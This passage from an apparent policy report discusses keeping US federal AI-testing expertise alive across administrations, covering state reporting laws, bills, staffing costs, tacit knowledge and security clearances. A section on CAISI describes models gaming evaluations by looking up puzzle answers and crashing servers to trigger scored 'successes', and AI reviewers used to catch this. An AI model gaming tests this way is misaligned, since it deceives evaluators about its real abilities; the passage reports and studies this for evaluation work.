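New York's law allows for a return to federal oversight. If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, New York can let developers follow those instead, provided they send the state copies of their federal reports. A new president could therefore set up a national system without first overturning the state one. New York can also share incident reports with other governments. By 2029 it could have two years of reports to share with a restored federal center, and California could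 have three.

The reports would help new federal staff learn which companies had disclosed problems early and which kinds of failure recurred. They would not replace test suites, and the quarterly summaries would cover only what the companies chose to assess. A state archive would be most useful to a later government if someone with testing experience had questioned the companies as the reports came in and recorded their answers.

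CDC directors have often come from state and local government. Tom Frieden came from New York City's health department in 2009, and Brenda Fitzgerald from Georgia's in 2017. Mandy Cohen, who became director in 2023, had earlier run North Carolina's health department. But state and federal health officials do similar work, such as investigating outbreaks and running vaccination programs, and use many of the same methods. An AI official who spent two years at DIGIT would return to the federal government with enforcement experience that few federal testers have, but their testing skills would be about two years out of date unless New York had begun testing models itself.

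A federal recruiting drive in 2029 could easily take much of a small state office's staff, especially if the new president belonged to the same party as the governor and wanted the same experts. Losing three people might matter little to Cal OES as a whole but could stop its AI work. IPA assignments are a partial remedy, because the state could expect its employees back. New York could also use its fees from developers to pay for a replacement, if it could find one.

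## Combining inside and outside work and protecting the center by law

An IPA assignment is one of several ways to work for the government without giving up a job elsewhere. These arrangements soften the choice between staying and leaving, because some testers can stay while others work outside and come back for a year or two. Congress could also write the federal center into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle while those testers are away.

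### Guest researchers, loans and contracts

In December 2025 the center invited outside experts to work with it through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Guest researchers work at the agency while another institution employs them. The center has offices in downtown San Francisco and Washington, so someone at METR in Berkeley could take part without moving.

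A sensible division would keep work that needs classified material or unreleased models inside government. IFP roughly follows this division in its staffing estimates. It budgets cautiously for research on backdoors and on making models resist attack, because outsiders can do much of that work. It also assigns few people to tests of general ability, which industry already does well, though it wants the center to run some of them as an independent check.

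An IPA assignment can last two years and be extended for two more, so a tester lent to the center in early 2027 could still be there when the next president arrives. But an agency can end a loan early or decline to renew it, which makes borrowed staff some of the easiest people for a hostile administration to remove. IFP calls loans a piecemeal solution that could not staff even a small version of the center. It also suggests that other agencies buy evaluations from the center under the Economy Act, which lets agencies pay each other for work. Evaluations bought by the Energy Department might keep a testing team busy even if the Commerce Department lost interest in it.

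### Paul Christiano's two roles

Christiano has tried to work inside and outside government at once. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. He joined the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and stayed through the change of president, the threatened layoffs and the institute's renaming.

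On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole company, and became a nonvoting observer on the board of the for-profit company.

He does not seem to have left the government first. The OpenAI Foundation introduced him as a current senior technical adviser at the center and said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), also said he would keep his Commerce post, though it wrongly called him the head of the center. Nobody has publicly confirmed since September that he still works there, so his government status in December 2026 is uncertain.

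The potential benefit is considerable because Christiano knows from government work what outside testers need from a company, and he now sits on a committee that can ask OpenAI's managers why testers did not get it. He has also been outspoken about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

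His recusal hurts the center because it takes him off its main work. The recusal covers every company's models, presumably because someone with duties to OpenAI would also have a conflict when judging a competitor. He could still advise on methods and hiring, but he can no longer train new testers by working through real evaluations with them.

Recusal also leaves part of the conflict of interest in place. If he is still at the center, his colleagues have to judge the models of a company that their senior adviser helps to govern. 凤凰网 reported that the dual role had raised such concerns and that the government had not formally responded.

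Some critics doubt OpenAI's motives too. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the for-profit company's board. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

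Combining roles would work better for testers whose other employer was a university or a group that takes no money from AI companies, because they would have far fewer reasons to recuse themselves.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

If Congress wrote the center into law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it or replace its duties by announcement. Transformer expects this stability would also help the center attract talent.

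The bill that has gone furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. Its duties would include testing American and foreign systems, and it could make voluntary agreements with companies for classified and unclassified evaluations.

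Several provisions deal with problems the center had in 2026. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. The secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. That cap is higher than ordinary federal pay but far below METR's top offer of $503,000. The center could exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, so an American tester could work in London and return. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget and staff shortages, so lawmakers would hear about an exodus sooner.

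Other provisions are weaker than they look. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so the bill would not have prevented the halt in June. It would also expire five years after enactment, so if it passed in 2027, it would cover the handover in January 2029 but lapse in 2032, during the next president's term.

The confidentiality clause could even make restoration harder. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. This should encourage companies to cooperate. But restoration includes acting on test results, and a company could argue that the ban covers results from tests it voluntarily gave the center access to run. Congress could avoid that dispute by specifying whether the clause covers the center's own findings.

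The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on expert hires. Transformer's sources attributed the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits how much new money a bill can authorize. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

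The bill has since stalled. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the June committee vote as the latest action. Other AI bills have also been delayed. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

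### The Great American AI Act and licensed auditors

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would formally establish the center, provide $100 million and block state laws on AI model development for three years.

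The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would put it in charge of licensing private organizations to audit AI models. Developers of the most advanced models would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, by contrast, would be optional for companies.

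A licensing system could preserve expertise both at auditing firms, which would keep their own testers in practice, and at the center, which would need staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one. A hostile administration could still license lax auditors or leave applications unanswered. If the draft became law in 2027, its limits on the states would last into 2030. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the limits could override the existing state laws on frontier developers. In that case, California and New York could do much less to make up for a neglected federal center in its first years.

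The draft had not become a bill by mid-November. Transformer judged that the draft's limits on state laws were too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" its chances in this Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September, Kelley reports. The bill does not appear to have become law.

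### A foundation to support NIST

A third proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation. Companies and philanthropies could use it to support work NIST is badly placed to do itself, such as large fellowship programs and partnerships with industry. Members of Congress introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in this one, but it has not become law.

For testers, the fellowships would matter most. If the administration cut the center's budget, the foundation might pay former staff to keep up their skills at a university or nonprofit until they could return. The president could not close the foundation by order. But IFP says the center would still need public money for its core work. Gifts from AI companies would also raise obvious questions about a center that tests their models. The foundation could reduce that problem by taking only philanthropic money for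 testing.

### What a limited or full center would cost

IFP estimates that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, compared with the $10 million to $15 million the center had in fiscal year 2026. The limited version could test important new models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, check Chinese models for propaganda and backdoors, and write basic standards. The full version could run more tests more often and help the intelligence agencies decide what to learn about foreign AI projects.

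IFP produced these figures by sorting the tasks in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement into four groups and estimating how many people each group would need. It consulted members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's institute. Its flat figure of about $350,000 per employee is 1.8 times the salary, to cover benefits and other internal costs.

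For the full center, the four groups come to $52 million:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

At $350,000 each, that would pay for about 150 people. IFP then adds managers and support staff, plus 10 percent for overhead, 10 percent for contracts, and 8 percent for computing.

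The computing allowance is less than $6 million a year, which may well be too low because testers have to run long tasks many times. The center would also need more engineers than IFP expects if better models soon made its tests useless. IFP acknowledges that the flat figure per employee is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

The limited center is politically feasible. The administration itself asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, including $16 million for an expansion that would support rapid testing of new models. It prepared the request before Mythos appeared. However, ABC News reports that the center's allocation was still $10 million in November.

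A friendly commerce secretary could also find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says leaders can move roughly 70 percent of it. The limited center would take about 3 percent of that flexible money and the full one about 11 percent. So if the account is similar in 2029, a lack of money need not delay the first competent evaluation for long. A hostile secretary could use the same discretion to take money from the center.

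### What a statute cannot do

None of these bills can supply experienced testers. H.R. 9363 permits the secretary to hire 15 highly paid experts, but a secretary who did not want them could leave the posts empty or fill them with people who had never run an evaluation. If the current team left, its successors would inherit the center's legal duties and files without the tacit knowledge needed to carry out those duties and use those files well.

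A law also cannot make a president follow the center's advice. A guaranteed place in White House meetings would help when officials decide through a formal process, but a director with that seat could easily have missed the informal conversations behind the June order on Anthropic's models. Transformer notes that neither the federal government nor the AI companies have any legal duty to listen to the center. H.R. 9363 would not change this, since it would give the director no regulatory or enforcement powers.

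Under H.R. 9363, the secretary would have to choose a qualified director, but the director's own job would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The White House could remove another director as quickly as it removed Collin Burns. Even a more prominent legal status might not help much. The director of the CDC needs Senate confirmation, and that did not protect Susan Monarez from dismissal.

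Congress could at least make interference easier to see. It could require the secretary to notify lawmakers when a director is removed, and to explain in writing, in a classified report if necessary, why a major decision went against the center's findings. A president could still remove a director or go against the findings, but the next administration would have a record of what the testers had found and who had overruled them.

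## What knowledge is lost when a technical team is dissolved

People who want testers to stay and people who want them to leave disagree first about where the center's expertise is. If it is mostly in test code, written procedures, or skills any good AI engineer has, a later government could hire new people and carry on. But breaking up the team would destroy some of the expertise if most of it is in a group of people who learned from one another. The same question arises outside AI. Agencies dropped projects when 18F, a federal technology team, closed in 2025, and others have lost experience by moving to new cities.

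### Lasers that would not work

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied the problem in the early 1970s by following physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

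Physicists deliberately held back some details from their articles, but even open laboratories left things out because they did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and a laser's top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) would stop the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

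The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory led others to believe they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which at least one of them found impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail instead, with complete success.

Collins later studied a measurement that took much longer to spread. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. The best Western measurements were about an eighth of the highest Russian figure, and some Western scientists doubted the Russians. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but both attempts failed. The Glasgow team got a comparable result in June 1999, after the Russian had come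 back for another week. One of its members soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The leader of the Glasgow team thought the team had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a figure after a morning of runs that agreed. Their Russian colleague kept measuring for days, changing the setup slightly each time, because many faults could make the figure too low and few could make it too high. AI testers have a similar problem when they try to measure the most a model can do, since a poor setup usually produces a low score.

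Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in this way. People keep some tricks to themselves. They leave out other details because they do not realize a visitor needs them, and the visitor does not know to ask. Some things are much easier to show than to describe. People also have useful habits whose importance nobody has noticed, and abilities they cannot explain, such as forming a grammatical sentence. Much of this tacit knowledge can be written down once somebody notices it.

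These cases suggest that expertise can survive outside the institution that developed it if a working team exists somewhere and newcomers can spend time with it. The Glasgow physicists needed about three weeks alongside the Russians, spread over a year. So a federal center that lost its testers might recover fairly quickly if its new staff could spend time at METR or the British institute, and much more slowly if they had only the old center's files.

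### Whether nuclear weapons skill can fade

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They accepted that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but argued that weapons designers' skill would be lost if they died without training successors. A country that wanted it back would then have to repeat something like the original invention.

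Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* was how hard it had been to copy the first bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. As Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledged, the Soviet effort also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill accounts for only part of the delay.

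When the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One did not knock over the tower that held the device. The designers were trying new materials and designs, though, which would have been risky even for experienced designers. Dennis adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

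The best evidence on the other side also comes from Livermore, which in 1964 asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They worked on it part-time for three years. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a weapons designer told them that their bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Able newcomers with a good library could evidently make a lot of progress. But the three physicists never had to build the bomb, and experienced designers calculated the results of the tests they proposed.

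MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves thought that someone willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Both sides' evidence fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Losing the federal testing team would probably also delay rebuilding without preventing it. The delay should be much shorter than for a bomb, because a new testing team could send its staff to learn from one that had already succeeded, which foreign weapons programs could seldom do.

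### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 submarine warhead. The government had made it in the 1980s, then closed the production plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76. The Government Accountability Office found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

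NNSA saw the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough to practice, experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes how each part went wrong. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and only partly resumed. The new plant opened about a year late. NNSA dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

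In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to finally develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready.

The modern process, which staff had reconstructed from historical records, caused the problem by producing purer Fogbank than the old one had. The material worked only with an impurity that the old process had left in it, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal. The original workers had probably never realized that the impurity mattered, so even much better records might not have mentioned it.

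NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex process, though it agreed that the retirements had made the job harder. GAO also blamed poor management, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought planning was at least as much at fault as the loss of trained staff. So it would be wrong to attribute the whole $69 million to lost knowledge.

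NNSA was overconfident, and a new president could easily make the same mistake in 2029. In its review of an earlier warhead program, the agency had warned against relying on the idea that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### What AI testers can write down

AI testers can write down more of their work than weapons workers could. They can keep the code and data for each test, the instructions they gave the model, the scoring rules, and transcripts of everything the model did. CAISI's work on cheating shows how much testers can preserve.

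In December 2025 Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman described on the center's research blog how they and their colleagues had searched old transcripts for cheating. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works. Some models looked up the answers, for example by searching the internet for solutions to hacking puzzles. Others gamed the automatic scoring. In one set of tasks, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular security flaw, but some instead flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, which the scoring system counted as a success.

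That trick accounted for successes in at least 4.8 percent of the transcripts for those tasks. Looking up answers to the hacking puzzles accounted for at least 0.3 percent, and the rates on a coding test were similarly low. Such rare cases barely change an average score and are hard to find by hand. At a rate of 0.3 percent, someone who read 100 random transcripts would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one case.

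So the center had AI models read the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how staff improved these reviewers by revising their instructions. The first versions flagged far too much, so staff checked the flagged cases themselves and tightened the rules. They also ran several AI reviewers on the same transcript, because disagreement often meant a rule was unclear. The reviewers improved when staff gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

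In this way, staff turned some of their judgment into written rules. The center later contributed its lessons to a joint paper with the British institute and other evaluators, which includes examples using Inspect Scout, a free tool for analyzing transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the paper as a step-by-step guide. A new team in 2029 could start from all of this without meeting anyone who wrote it.

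### What testers learn from one another

Noticing that a test is broken takes more judgment. CAISI had been telling models not to look up any information about the security flaw they were supposed to exploit. Staff eventually decided that this was too strict, since a human expert would normally download the software's source code and study it. They changed the rule to allow that but still forbid looking up a ready-made attack. A future team can easily copy the new rule, but it will have to work out for itself what to allow in new tests.

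The center also discovered that it had been running a coding test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation did not specify which was right, and staff learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that other groups had posted. Much like the laser builders' capacitor, internet access was a detail nobody thought to mention, and an isolated team could have missed the difference for years.

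Getting a model to show its full ability is probably even harder. Britain's institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found, among other faults, models refusing to do a task and problems with their tools (UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). Either can produce a low score that is poor evidence of what the model could do for a determined criminal. A tester has to suspect the score, find the fault, fix it and decide when to stop trying. This takes much the same patience that the Glasgow physicists learned.

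An inexperienced team might not know that it was failing. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so its builders could easily tell that it worked. But Collins found that physicists looking for gravitational waves in the early 1970s could not agree on whether a good detector should detect anything. AI testing is closer to the gravitational wave case, because nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new model is. A new team could report reassuringly low scores for months, and officials would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

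Testers also need companies and intelligence agencies to trust them. The Glasgow team came to believe the Russian result after watching the Russians work for a few days, and kept believing it through months of failure. Such trust is partly personal. A company's agreement with the center would outlast the staff, but the company's engineers would decide for themselves how frank to be with the newcomers. Collins found that competing laser laboratories never flatly refused a visit but often didn't volunteer information the visitor hadn't asked for. One scientist claimed to have "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An AI company could treat an inexperienced tester the same way without breaking any agreement.

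People who leave keep some of this trust, and a company that respected a tester at the center would probably still talk to them after they moved to METR. But relationships with intelligence agencies are much harder to maintain from outside the government.

### Why the old knowledge may be worth little

Someone who favors leaving can accept all of this and reply that the knowledge will soon be out of date. New Fogbank had to work in an old warhead, whereas nobody in 2029 will urgently need to test a model from 2025. On this view, a government that has forgotten how to test 2025 models will have lost very little.

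The center's examples support this. CAISI found four cases of models solving hacking puzzles with answers from the internet, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. None of the older models it checked did so. OpenAI released both models after February 2025, when Elizabeth Kelly left the institute, so anyone who stopped testing then would have missed this behavior. A tester who stopped at the end of 2025 would have known mainly about looked-up answers and crashed servers, and would have been poorly prepared for July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

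AI agents can now also do much of the engineering that once required a team. They can write test code, build the software around a model, try out many setups and read the transcripts. Dennis gives PCR, a method of copying DNA, as an example of another technical skill that was automated. At first it worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that staff need only learn to use. If AI testing is automated in the same way, a few good engineers with the latest agents might do better in 2029 than veterans who last did this work in 2025.

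Technical knowledge very likely goes out of date when it isn't used, wherever the person works. An official who stays at the center without access to new models will fall behind, just like one who leaves to write policy memos, but someone who leaves for METR or Britain's institute will keep up.

PCR could be automated because the reaction stayed the same while engineers worked on it. AI models keep changing, so testers have to work out each time what a fair test would be, which weakens the argument that a working team doesn't matter. Collins similarly argues that new experiments in any science go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and that people learn to do them mostly from one another. AI reviewers don't remove this problem, because someone has to check their judgments, and a model that can hide its cheating from a person might also hide it from a reviewer of similar ability.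 Rapid change makes old knowledge less valuable, but it makes people who have kept up with the changes more useful.

### Which knowledge ages fastest

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI testing skills go out of date, so any timetable is partly guesswork. The techniques for getting the best performance out of a particular model, and the software built around it, may stay useful for only months. Lists of known ways that models cheat on tests probably last somewhat longer, since new models may cheat in old ways as well as new ones. Contacts at AI companies last until the people change jobs, which often happens soon in this field.

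Some parts of a test suite stay useful longer than others, which may explain why IFP expects test suites to last for years while Dean Ball reported that models quickly outgrow them. The chemistry of a nerve agent does not change, so an expert's account of which steps are hard for a novice should still be useful in 2029. But test questions based on that account become useless for comparing models once they all get full marks. It would make sense for the center to preserve its experts' reasoning about each danger at least as carefully as the questions.

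Habits of mind should last longest. A tester who has seen a dangerous ability appear only after the tenth change of setup will probably always be wary of a low score. People who have handled results inside government also know which officials need them, how to explain uncertainty to someone with ten minutes to spare, and what a company left out last time. Old transcripts also keep some value because later testers can search them with better tools, as CAISI did when it found cheating in evaluations it had already run.

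A tester who returned in 2029 after four years away would therefore still have good judgment but would need to relearn most of the technique. This might take weeks or months if an active team could teach them. With nobody to learn from, they would face much the same difficulty as the physicists who tried to build a laser from journal articles.

### How to find out

The government could test much of this directly. It could give the same new model to three small groups: current testers, former testers who have been away for at least two years, and strong engineers who have never tested a model. All three groups would have the center's written guidance and the same AI agents. The organizers would hide some broken tasks in the test and add transcripts with known cases of cheating. They would then compare the groups on how much ability they drew out of the model, how many faults they found and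 how long they took.

A smaller version would cost very little. CAISI recommends keeping the labels that human reviewers assign to transcripts, so that evaluators can check later versions of their tools against them. The center could also use these labels to test new employees, asking them to judge the same transcripts on their first day and every month afterward, and measuring how long they took to match experienced staff. Testing the experienced staff on transcripts from newer models would show whether their judgment was still a good standard.

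If the engineers did about as well as the current testers, the center's published methods would preserve most of what matters, and its staff could leave with much less risk to a later government. If the former testers started badly but caught up within a few weeks, time away would do little harm as long as some team, inside or outside government, had stayed in practice. It would be worrying if the engineers and the former testers both confidently reported low scores and missed the planted faults. A government that had let its team dissolve would then need experienced people working beside the new staff from the start, and should not rely on the new team's reassuring results until those people had checked them.

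## Security clearances and access to classified testing

A tester who returns to government in 2029 may still know how to run an evaluation but lack the clearance to read the intelligence behind it. How much this would slow restoration depends on how long clearances last and how much testing the government has classified by then.

### How someone gets a clearance

A person can get a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor with classified work, sponsors them for a particular job. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues describe the steps in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. The applicant gets a conditional job offer, fills in a long questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints. The agency checks credit, citizenship and law enforcement databases, and may then let the applicant start work or hold an interim clearance. An investigator reviews records and may interview the applicant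 and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does more than 95 percent of these investigations. Finally, an adjudicator at the sponsoring agency decides whether the applicant is eligible, using 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and foreign influence.

A person who is eligible for a clearance can read classified information only if the agency also grants the clearance and the person needs that particular information for their work. Some intelligence is held in compartments with their own controls, so a tester with a Top Secret clearance could not automatically read an intelligence agency's report on a Chinese AI company.

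Only US citizens qualify for a security clearance, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies. Applicants also have to report close foreign contacts. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the government has no blacklist of countries. Still, an American who had spent three years at Britain's AI Security Institute would have many colleagues to report.

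The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now runs automated checks on them continuously and asks for a new questionnaire every five years. The checks stop when someone leaves cleared work, and the government then has less reason to assume that the person's circumstances haven't changed.

### The Energy Department's separate system

The Energy Department controls access to nuclear weapons information through its own clearances, which it calls access authorizations. The lower level, L, roughly corresponds to Secret, and the higher level, Q, to Top Secret. OPM's manual on vetting federal workers (2026) shows that the same investigation can support either system. A tester with a Top Secret clearance should therefore not need a second full investigation to get a Q, but the Energy Department would still have to decide for itself whether to grant it.

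The Department of Energy's clearance requirements differ slightly from other agencies', according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Rules for reinstating a clearance can differ much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, also issues L and Q clearances. It reinstates them only within 24 months, and only if the person has stayed with the same employer, according to its *Reinstatement of access authorization*.

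One of the risks the center was set up to study is that AI models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2024 to find out whether its models could do this. Staff without clearances can hardly judge this, because the correct answers are often secret.

### How long clearances take

In January to March 2026, the latest period with complete official figures, the average case took 85 days from start to finish at the Secret level and 148 days at the Top Secret level, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, projected 82 and 146 days for the following quarter. Top Secret cases took 220 days as recently as the summer of 2025, but both averages are still about twice the council's targets of 40 and 75 days.

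These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The council has begun counting every case, but only for the investigation stage, and this raised the latest Top Secret average for that stage from 67 days to 82. Comparisons with earlier years are also risky, because GAO found in December 2025 that much of the official data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

Contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that they wait 197 days for a new Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. A Top Secret case spends 126 of those days with adjudicators, after the investigation has ended.

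Most new workers do not have to wait this long to start. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent can begin after a preliminary decision, though only some agencies supplied data. For high-risk jobs, that decision recently took 24 days on average. It does not necessarily let people see classified information. For that, they need an interim clearance, which the agency can withdraw at any time. According to Jones's *The 24-Month Clock*, interim clearances for contractors' employees last no more than a year unless the government extends them.

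Moving between agencies should be much quicker. Jones says an agency is supposed to decide within five business days whether to accept a clearance that is still current. It can normally rely on the earlier investigation if that is less than seven years old. An investigation completed in 2024, when the institute was hiring its first staff, would meet that test until 2031.

### How long someone can be away

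People who leave cleared work usually still have two years to return. *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work* (Kyzer, 2026) reported in July that those who return within that time may be able to regain their clearance without starting over. The government has been moving toward a three-year limit for everyone and has studied a five-year limit for veterans, but neither change had taken effect.

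Other sources seem to disagree about the two-year limit. Jones points out that the federal rule for contractors has had no such limit since 2021. It requires only that a person's eligibility be current and their investigation recent enough. But the Pentagon's computer system still enforces the old limit. DCSA's *CSR Tips and Tricks* shows that a security officer who enters a break of more than 24 months gets an error message and cannot send the request. For shorter breaks, *Sitting in LOJ?*, a guide for people whose clearances have gone inactive, says DCSA generally handles reinstatement requests within three business days.

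OPM's manual, updated in September 2026, already directs agencies to guidance that sorts breaks in service into three groups: under 36 months, 36 months to five years, and longer. ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding* describes the process for the first two. Someone away for less than 36 months would fill in a new questionnaire and give fingerprints, and would need no new investigation if nothing worrying came up. Someone away for 36 months to five years would also go through selected checks, but not a full investigation.

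DCSA will not apply this system until it adopts a new set of investigations, a step ClearanceJobs expected in fiscal year 2027. The FBI began using the new investigations in April 2026, and the council wants every investigating agency to offer them by the end of September 2027. Meeting that deadline would leave more than a year before the next inauguration. But the council rates progress on this part of the reform as "poor", so an official deciding whether to resign now would be wise to plan on two years.

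The choice of rule makes a large difference to people who leave before 2029:

| Left cleared work | Time away on 20 January 2029 | Under the two-year limit | Under the planned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 47 months | Full new investigation | Questionnaire and selected checks |
| December 2026 | 25 months | Full new investigation | Questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 1 February 2027 | Just under 24 months | Reinstatement | Questionnaire and fingerprints |

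Under the two-year limit, someone who resigned in December 2026 would lose eligibility for reinstatement about a month before the January 2029 inauguration. Leaving after 20 January 2027 would keep reinstatement possible on inauguration day, but someone who left on 1 February would have only 12 days under the new president to find a sponsor, and few new administrations hire technical staff that fast. An official who wanted six months to find a sponsor would have to stay until late July 2027.

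The planned rules would nearly remove this problem. The institute got its first director in February 2024, so nobody who left it could have been away for five years by January 2029.
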